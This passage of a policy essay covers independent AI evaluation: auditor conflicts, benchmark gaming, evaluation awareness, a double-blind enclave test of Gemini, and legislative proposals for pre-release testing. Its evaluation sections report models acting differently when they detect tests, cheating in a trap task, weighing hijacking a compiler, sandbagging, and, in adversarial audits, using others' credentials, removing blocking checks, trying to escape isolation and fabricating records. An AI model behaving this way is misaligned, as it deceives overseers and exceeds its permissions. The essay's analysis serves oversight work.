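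METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. In September a writer alleged that some of its money comes from philanthropies linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation owns Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it and quoted the head of one of those philanthropies, who said that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which counts against the idea that its independence has been compromised, but it would help if every evaluator published its funders.

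Anthropic has also chosen a commercial partner, Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the field badly needs more people. However, Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they believe that AI is safe. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

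Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. They propose that a nonprofit body oversee the auditors and have the power to withdraw their accreditation. This body would be modelled on the board that the United States created for accounting firms after Enron. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

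There is good evidence that who chooses and pays auditors affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment that randomly assigned auditors to about half of several hundred factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors chosen by factories often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

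A government could copy much of this for AI by charging developers a levy and assigning auditors from an approved list. Random assignment would be difficult because so few groups are qualified, and a judgement about a company's safety culture is harder to repeat than a reading from a chimney. A second auditor could still repeat part of the work. In the code review example, they could draw a new sample of 200 changes and see whether the results agree.

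## What a test can and cannot show

Auditors, governments and developers all rely on testing the model itself. Publishing the test questions lets anyone judge whether they are good, but makes them unreliable for testing later models. If the questions stay secret, testers can reuse them, but the public has to trust the tester's account of what the scores measure.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues credit public benchmarks, whose questions are published, with giving researchers shared goals and speeding up progress. But models had nearly mastered GLUE, a public set of language tasks, within a year of its launch. When anyone can train on the questions, it is hard to tell how much of a rise in scores is genuine improvement.

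Even when test questions are kept secret, results can mislead in several other ways, most of which do not require anyone to lie.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests and found that the site had quietly let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and withdraw any scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also did a lot of private testing.

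A score combines a model's real ability with some luck, such as which questions users happened to ask. Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good and that luck follows a bell curve. Statisticians measure the spread of such a curve in standard deviations. About two-thirds of scores fall within one standard deviation of the true level, and only 2.3% land more than two above it. A single version therefore has a 2.3% chance of looking that much better than it is. With 27 versions, the chance that at least one does so is much higher:

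1 − 0.9772^27 ≈ 0.46

If a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will on average be about two standard deviations above the versions' true level. For example, if the true level is 70% and the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, the company can expect to publish a score of about 76%.

Real versions differ in quality, so it makes sense for a company to release the one that did best. But it is a mistake to publish the score that got it chosen, because that score is partly luck. Testing the chosen version again on new questions gives a fair estimate, since the luck does not carry over. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing ten versions and keeping the best raised the published score by about 100 points on the Arena's scale. They want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for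 example to three versions at a time. Even with three equally good versions, the highest score would still be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average.

In tests of dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, so a developer would benefit from reporting only its lowest result. Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. If the developer ran the test 27 times, the lowest score would be about 40%, and the developer could truthfully report that score. Readers can spot this only if they know how many times the developer ran the test. The American state laws require only summaries of results, which may not include that number.

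Private testing also gives companies users' questions and votes, which are useful for training. Google received an estimated 19.2% of all the data the Arena collected, OpenAI 20.4%, and 83 models with downloadable weights a combined 29.7%. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is evidence of what a company could gain, but it doesn't show what Google did with its share. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the site.

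### Questions that leak into training data

A model trained on Arena data learns what kind of question to expect. *Contamination* is worse, because the model has been trained on the test questions themselves, and perhaps the answers. It can easily happen by accident, for instance if somebody has posted the test on a forum.

One way to look for contamination is to compare a model's results on old and new questions. Truong and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of the ten recent ones. The recent problems might have been harder, but such a large gap suggests that GPT-4 had memorised some of the older answers.

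Trask, Messing and colleagues summarise two broader studies in *Double Blind Evals* (2026). In 2024 Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models they examined. In 2026 Schaeffer and colleagues found that such contamination inflates scores, and that the effect grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. This matters for frontier models, which tend to be large, because the same leak could raise a large model's score more than a small one's and exaggerate the difference between them.

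Whether contamination makes a model look safer depends on the test. If biology questions leak into the training data, the model will seem more capable in biology than it is, and its developer may add unnecessary safeguards. A leaked list of harmful requests is more dangerous, because the model may learn to refuse those requests but still answer them when they are worded differently.

Testing a model can leak the test questions. An evaluator who uses an API sends every question to the developer's computers. Developers sign contracts and promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator usually cannot verify this. Truong and colleagues contrast this with school exams, because a computer can store the whole test while students cannot remember much of it.

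### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the questions. This ability, called *evaluation awareness*, matters because the model may then behave better than it would in real use, or hide an ability by doing badly on purpose.

The weapons chapter of Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has less than a page on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Mowshowitz considers it unclear how much Argon's greater awareness affected the results, with evidence in both directions. He also quotes Argon's reasoning about whether to hijack a compiler, a program that turns code into a form computers can run. Argon decided against this because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This was the right choice, but the reason was that researchers might find out, which would not apply if Argon thought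 nobody was watching.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They also wrote this, wrongly, in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

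All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Hsu and Arnesen think the important factor was how a model interpreted the test's purpose. When models correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they took it as a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match test cases with real ones, and that six models are a small sample.

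In a small experiment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often when it was told that it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one rather obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds up, an evaluator who gave Fable 5.2 a task that was obviously a test would seriously underestimate how often it cheats.

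These results make evaluation awareness hard to correct for. If models always behaved better in tests, an evaluator could treat a good score as the best case. Since some behave worse, the evaluator does not know whether to adjust the score up or down.

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so counting mentions gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes tests. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning them, and that OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

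More realistic tests help for a while. OpenAI found that stronger models are better at detecting made-up data, inconsistent responses from software tools, and obstacles that look deliberately placed. According to Infobae, a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even replaying real conversations does not always work, because the evaluator has to simulate the tools' responses and may get a detail wrong.

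### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that an evaluator has avoided all these problems, runs a test 3,000 times and sees no failures. The model could still fail occasionally. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^3000. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

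(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

The auditor's rule of dividing 3 by the sample size comes from this. A failure rate of 0.1% would mean a million failures over a billion similar uses. The true number might be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that.

The limit falls only in proportion to the number of trials, so an evaluator would need 3 million trials without a failure to bring it down to one in a million. This is affordable for short questions, which a computer can ask and mark automatically, but not for long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the British institute's simulated network cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and 3 million about $500 million.

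The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If an evaluator writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times, the 3,000 trials provide much less information than 3,000 separate questions would. In the extreme case where rewording never changes the result, the evaluator has effectively run only 30 trials, and the limit rises to about 10%.

Another assumption is that real use resembles the test. This is false when someone is trying to misuse the model, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. If each independent attempt to get around a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

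Evaluators can look for failures deliberately instead of sampling at random. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. For the audits, OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for bad behaviour. Infobae reports that the agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave an isolated environment and fabricating records. A search like this finds rare failures much faster than random sampling. But it does not measure how often they happen in normal use, because the auditors chose the situations most likely to cause them.

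This uncertainty matters more when the potential harm is severe. A chatbot that gives a rude answer once in a thousand conversations is a nuisance, but no company should release one that gives usable instructions for a biological weapon at that rate. Because 3,000 clean trials could not rule out that rate, there is a strong reason to keep monitoring a model after release and to have more than one safeguard.

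### A double-blind test of Gemini

Google DeepMind has tried a technical solution to contamination. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced a test in which Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

Google worked with four organisations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an AI auditing nonprofit, ran one test with questions from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own questions, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft.

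The method Trask and colleagues describe relies on a secure enclave, which hides its contents even from the machine's operator. After Google and the evaluator agree on a test, one of them rents and starts the enclave. In the pilot, it ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 chip, both designed for such protected computing. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key, which it creates at the start and destroys at the end. Whoever started the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers over it.

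Google and the evaluator then need to know exactly what software is running in the enclave. They find out through *attestation*, which is signed proof of what the enclave has loaded. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs the hashes with a key based on secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

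Each side also supplies a new random number for the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a current one. Google and the evaluator separately compare the fingerprints with those of the software they expect. If any fingerprint doesn't match, they send nothing.

If everything matches, Google uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the code for the test. They can first exchange mock versions to check that their code works together.

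Each side must then approve the other's code, because a hidden instruction could copy the questions or the weights out of the enclave. This is awkward when the code contains trade secrets. PySyft lets either side black out parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list could include adding two sets of numbers, for example, but not sending data over the internet. The enclave checks the blacked-out parts against the list, so the other side can approve code it has not fully read.

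Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the results to the side or sides they agreed on, and shuts down.

For the first test, AVERI used questions that MLCommons had held in reserve and that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff judged the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could see neither the questions nor the model's responses. Trask and colleagues did not publish any scores. They wanted to find out whether the method works with assets that both sides want to protect. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British institute had used only public material: GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a biology dataset.

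### How much trust the pilot still required

The security of an enclave depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not working together against the user. An evaluator would normally expect the cloud provider to be neutral, but here Google ran the cloud service and also owned the model being tested. The evaluators could still rely on Intel and Nvidia being separate companies. However, Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's attestation report, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google.

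Some of Google's code could be neither inspected nor restricted to the agreed list, because Gemini depends on proprietary software and replacing it with open-source components would have taken too much engineering work for the pilot. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because the build process uses private signing keys.

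None of this suggests that Google looked at the questions. The pilot protected AVERI's questions much better than an ordinary API would have. But "double-blind" overstates how secure the pilot was, and a regulator in a dispute with Google should probably want stronger proof. Using another company's cloud and having the attestation report independently verified would each remove a conflict of interest.

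The method also has to work for larger models. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, while the H100 in the pilot has 80. The model would need at least 13 such chips, and the system would have to protect the connections between them. The protection adds less than 5% to the computation. Trask and colleagues found that the slowest part was getting people to review the code and sign the legal agreements.

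Double-blind testing mainly addresses contamination. If it works as intended, the developer can't train later models on the questions, so the evaluator can reuse them. It doesn't help if a model has already learned the questions elsewhere, which is why AVERI's use of unseen questions was important.

Attestation does little to prevent selective reporting. Google could privately test 27 versions on similar questions and submit only the best one to the enclave, or the parties could agree to keep a bad result secret. Attestation could at least help show that Google released the version that passed, if the enclave also recorded a fingerprint of the weights.

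Double-blind testing also does not prevent evaluation awareness. Isaac and colleagues compare contamination to a student seeing the exam paper in advance. A double-blind test hides the questions from the company, but the model still has to read them and may recognise them as a test. Trask and colleagues speculate, without having tested the idea, that enclaves might help contain models with strong hacking skills. If a model altered its own weights or test environment, it would no longer match the attested fingerprint and the enclave would shut down.

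### Publishing the design but not the questions

Double-blind testing hides the evaluator's questions, so nobody else can tell whether they are any good. An evaluator could ask badly worded questions or mark correct answers as wrong, and neither Google nor the public would notice. As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content (mainly the questions and correct answers) private and making its design public. The design is what the test is meant to measure, together with evidence that it measures this.

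The College Board runs the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later university grades, including for different groups of students. A university can therefore decide how much weight to give the SAT without seeing the next exam.

AI benchmarks vary widely in what they disclose:

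| Test | Questions | Design |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | Public | Public, with detailed documentation |
| Face recognition test (NIST) | Secret, often even after the test | Published methods, limited detail on tasks |
| SEAL (Scale AI) | Secret | Only broad categories are public |

HELM is the easiest to check and the easiest to train on. SEAL is the hardest on both counts, and outsiders have to trust its operator, Scale AI, more because it is a private company. Truong and colleagues warn that companies that run secret benchmarks may also sell consulting to the developers they rank, and could shape a test to suit a client.

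NIST has a good record of testing face recognition software. It tests all the companies' software on the same hidden photographs and publishes detailed results, so a police force can compare products and no company can prepare for the photographs in advance. CAISI, which is part of NIST, could resume publishing its results in the same way without revealing its questions.

For a test of dangerous biological knowledge, an evaluator could publish the skills it covers, the number of questions, how experts checked the questions, how specialists and beginners scored, and how often two markers agreed. Readers could then tell whether a model's score is alarming. A score of 60% probably is if beginners score 20% and specialists 65%.

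Truong and colleagues would also keep scoring thresholds private, to make a test harder to game. This makes sense for a ranking but much less for a safety test. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer kept its promise to add safeguards at a certain score if they don't know the score. A developer might try to score just under a public threshold, but hidden questions make that difficult to do reliably.

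The public still has to trust somebody to write good questions. A second group of experts could review the questions in confidence. When the evaluator replaces old questions, it could also publish a random selection of them, leaving out any that would help someone build a weapon. If many of the old questions turned out to be ambiguous or trivial, people would know to distrust the earlier scores.

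## Proposals to make testing a condition of release

In the United States and Britain, a developer can still release a model that outsiders have never tested, or one that did badly in their tests. Company leaders and members of Congress have proposed rules to change this. They disagree most about what should happen if a tester finds a serious danger or does not finish in time. Some would still let the developer release the model, while others would make the developer wait for permission.

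### Hassabis's standards body

In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. AI companies would probably provide most of the new body's funding too, because it would need expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

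The body would choose benchmarks and set thresholds on them. A model that reached the thresholds would count as frontier, whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer released the weights. This definition would cover capable models trained with little computation, which the state laws miss. But a developer would not know whether its model qualified until it had trained it. Hassabis also does not specify who would run the benchmarks.

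At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models "up to 30 days before release". Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could share its model the day before release and still claim to have taken part. The body would test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons or pose other severe risks, and whether AI agents try to get around safeguards or deceive people. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests. The body would consult the companies when developing its first tests, and later write secret tests of its own.

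Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", developers could offer a model in the United States only if it had passed. Hassabis leaves open who would decide that the assessment was ready and what result would count as a pass. A company could therefore support compulsory testing in principle while arguing for years that the tests were not yet good enough. But he allows for much stronger action if the risks become serious, including a slowdown that the body would coordinate among the leading developers.

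The plan includes few transparency measures. The body would encourage developers to publish model cards with technical details but would not require it, and Hassabis does not propose publishing the test results. California already requires more than this from large developers. Under the compulsory version of his plan, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had to pass testing before its release in March 2025, but Google could still have published the model card three weeks late.

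### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Gary Marcus want

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. Under the plan, Congress would give CAISI permanent legal powers and enough money, and then require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. OpenAI's plan would therefore inform the public better than Hassabis's, but would be worse at stopping a dangerous model.

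The evaluation would have a legal deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. Unless Congress greatly increased CAISI's budget, missed deadlines might often leave developers free to go ahead.

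OpenAI also wants large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. That would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate. Its position has softened, however. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models a few years ago.

Dario Amodei goes further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that Anthropic published in June. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. The testers could work for a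 government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

Anthropic's draft bill, which it showed to members of Congress in the autumn, is narrower. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would also have to publish safety plans and a report on each new model.

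Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, export controls halted access to two of its models on 12 June, and it restored access on 1 July. A court would protect a developer from an official acting on a grudge. But it is hard to prove that a model nobody has used yet poses an *imminent* risk, so the power might rarely be usable before a release, when it would be most useful. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

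On 30 November Amodei published a tougher outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he wants risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, government authority to block unsafe models, and evaluators based inside companies. He also suggests a possible 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model could help build its successor.

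Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wants testing to be mandatory, transparent and independent. He told a Senate committee in May 2023 that AI systems should go through a safety review before wide release, as new drugs do at the Food and Drug Administration, and that an agency should be able to recall them afterwards. Hassabis's plan would initially meet none of his three conditions, because testing would be voluntary, publication would be optional and the tests would be partly the companies' own work. OpenAI's plan would make testing mandatory and fairly transparent, but a developer could still ignore the result. Marcus's conditions do not specify who should pay for testing, although a tester that depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests would hardly be independent.

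### Three bills in Congress

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that every model trained with more than 10^26 operations undergo compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before release. Developers would have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

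*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills now before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the least prescriptive proposal. Under the version she introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, a new under secretary would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that companies would have to publish information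 about their models and write plans for managing severe risks. The regulator would receive unredacted assessment reports, but the legislation tracker PolicyRisk notes that the public could not obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act.

Trahan has since rewritten the bill, so far without Obernolte's support. The July version would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November she released an outline that would let states keep stricter laws. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

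Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model, although independent organisations would do the testing. If officials do nothing, a developer has to wait under an approval system, whereas it can release its model under a blocking system such as FRONTIER's. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, even though the president's June order rules out compulsory approval.

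Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals. It is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing the work.

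SAFE covers internal use, which is a big advantage. A test that applied only to releases would have missed the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

| Proposal | Who tests | Standard | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Industry-funded standards body, with federal help | The body's own tests | Nobody at first; later the body, by failing a model |
| OpenAI | CAISI | CAISI's evaluation, with no pass mark | Nobody |
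| Amodei's June essay | Government agency or authorised private testers | "High standards of safety" in four risk areas | The government |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Evaluations under a new regulator | The government, by refusing approval |
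| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Government safety standards | Commerce secretary |

Hashim and colleagues do not discuss who would pay for testing under the three bills, or how much of the results the public would see under MONITOR and SAFE. Government employees would do the testing under SAFE, so taxpayers would presumably pay unless Congress added a fee. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed such a fee as part of a much broader plan that would require AI companies to have a federal charter to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the charter fees would fund the authority that manages the testing.

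### The chances of a law

The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join them if every Democrat agreed.

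Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strong AI rules, thinks this is probably possible. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects overriding a veto to be very hard. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so it would need the support of at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

Even so, the administration is asking more of developers than it did in September. Hashim and colleagues report that its task force on superintelligence has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. California may also act before Congress. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom published on 18 November. Under them, the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing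 throughout a model's development and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to pursue them.

### Britain's promised law

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. That July, the new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out plans for new laws, only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and it did not name a bill. In June 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed regulation by at least another year because they wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright.

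Britain still has no law that makes developers submit models for testing, so Google DeepMind can legally release a model from its London headquarters without showing it to AISI. The 63 parliamentarians who wrote to Hassabis in 2025 could only ask Google to keep its promises. If Parliament passed such a law, Britain would have an advantage over the United States because it already has a well-funded testing institute.

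### Would approval take too long?

David Sacks, an investor who has served as Trump's AI adviser, called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices notorious for their queues. He warns in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that models would pile up waiting for approval.

This worry is reasonable, because approval in some other industries takes so long that a frontier model would be obsolete by the end of it. The FAA usually takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug in about ten months, but only after years of clinical trials.

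Testing an AI model can be faster than testing a drug, because a tester can run many copies of the model at once and doesn't have to wait for patients to recover. AISI took four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and a regulator can build such a test before the next model arrives. The number of models is a bigger problem. Google announced four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, so a law would have to specify which updates need a new test. It should also let developers fix a dangerous flaw at once and report the change afterwards.

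More money and firm deadlines can shorten the queue. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to time limits in return. Review times roughly halved over the decade. However, Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 new drugs and biological medicines approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that those the FDA had approved close to its deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. This is a reason for caution about tight deadlines, though it does not prove that the reviewers rushed.

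OpenAI's deadline would be riskier than the FDA's because a developer could release its model if CAISI's evaluation ran late, whereas a drug stays off the market when the FDA runs late. A better rule might let CAISI extend the deadline once if it published its reasons. The developer would then know the longest possible wait.

Legislation can cause longer delays than testing does. The SAFE draft would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem.

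### Who would control the tester?

Companies that help design and pay for a test may get an easy one. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits Anthropic with proposing something a court could enforce, but warns that a regulated company tends to set a standard it can meet. The same concern applies to the first tests under Hassabis's proposal, which the standards body would develop in consultation with Google and its rivals.

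FINRA's record is mixed. A 2009 internal review found that between 2003 and 2005 FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources about the financier Allen Stanford, whose $7 billion fraud did not collapse until 2009. Staff had not investigated properly, partly because they doubted that FINRA had authority over his main product. But public control does not guarantee a good regulator either, since the SEC, a government agency, failed to act on repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud.

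The two industries also differ in their number of firms. FINRA collects fees from more than 3,000 firms, so it does not depend on any one of them. The Institute for Security and Technology puts the number of frontier AI developers at roughly five. If each paid an equal share, each would supply a fifth of the standards body's income. A company that could withhold its share would have a lot of influence over the body, so the payments would have to be compulsory from the beginning, even while the tests were voluntary.

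The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency. An AI regulator would also be tempted to rely on developers' employees, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

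The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are so few developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Fathom, a nonprofit, favors private verifiers instead. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that technology moves too fast for fixed rules, and that competing verifiers will work better if they are accountable for real-world outcomes. But developers could choose the most lenient verifier unless the regulator assigned one, as happened in the Gujarat experiment.

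Politicians can also misuse a power to block releases. Amodei wants safeguards against favouritism, and Anthropic has reason to worry because the Pentagon banned the company in February. Public criteria and a quick appeal to a court would help. But if a court had to approve every blocking order in advance, a dangerous model might be in use before the judge ruled.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

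A month of testing and legal work costs Google little but could use up a start-up's money, so most of the proposals leave small companies out. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* similarly argues for basing coverage on large research investments.

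These exemptions address the objection about cost fairly well, but a threshold based on money can miss a small company with a dangerous model. Hassabis's benchmark threshold would cover that company, and the government could test its model for free instead of exempting it.

Required tests would be harder for open-weight developers to pass. Testers can reasonably pass a closed model if its filters stop dangerous requests, because the developer controls the filters. They would have to judge an open model without its safeguards, since users can remove them. Two equally capable models could then get different results, and the rule would favour companies such as Google that keep their weights secret.

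This would not necessarily be unfair. Nobody can recall weights after their release, so testing beforehand matters more for open models than for closed ones. But a rule that blocked the release of every capable open model would deprive independent researchers of the models they can study most closely. The open-source seats on Hassabis's board would give open-source developers a say in which models to block.

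### Models from abroad

Sacks also argues that testing would handicap American companies against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Under Hassabis's plan, however, all frontier models on the American market, including Chinese ones, would have to pass testing, just as the FDA reviews foreign drugs and the FAA checks European aircraft.

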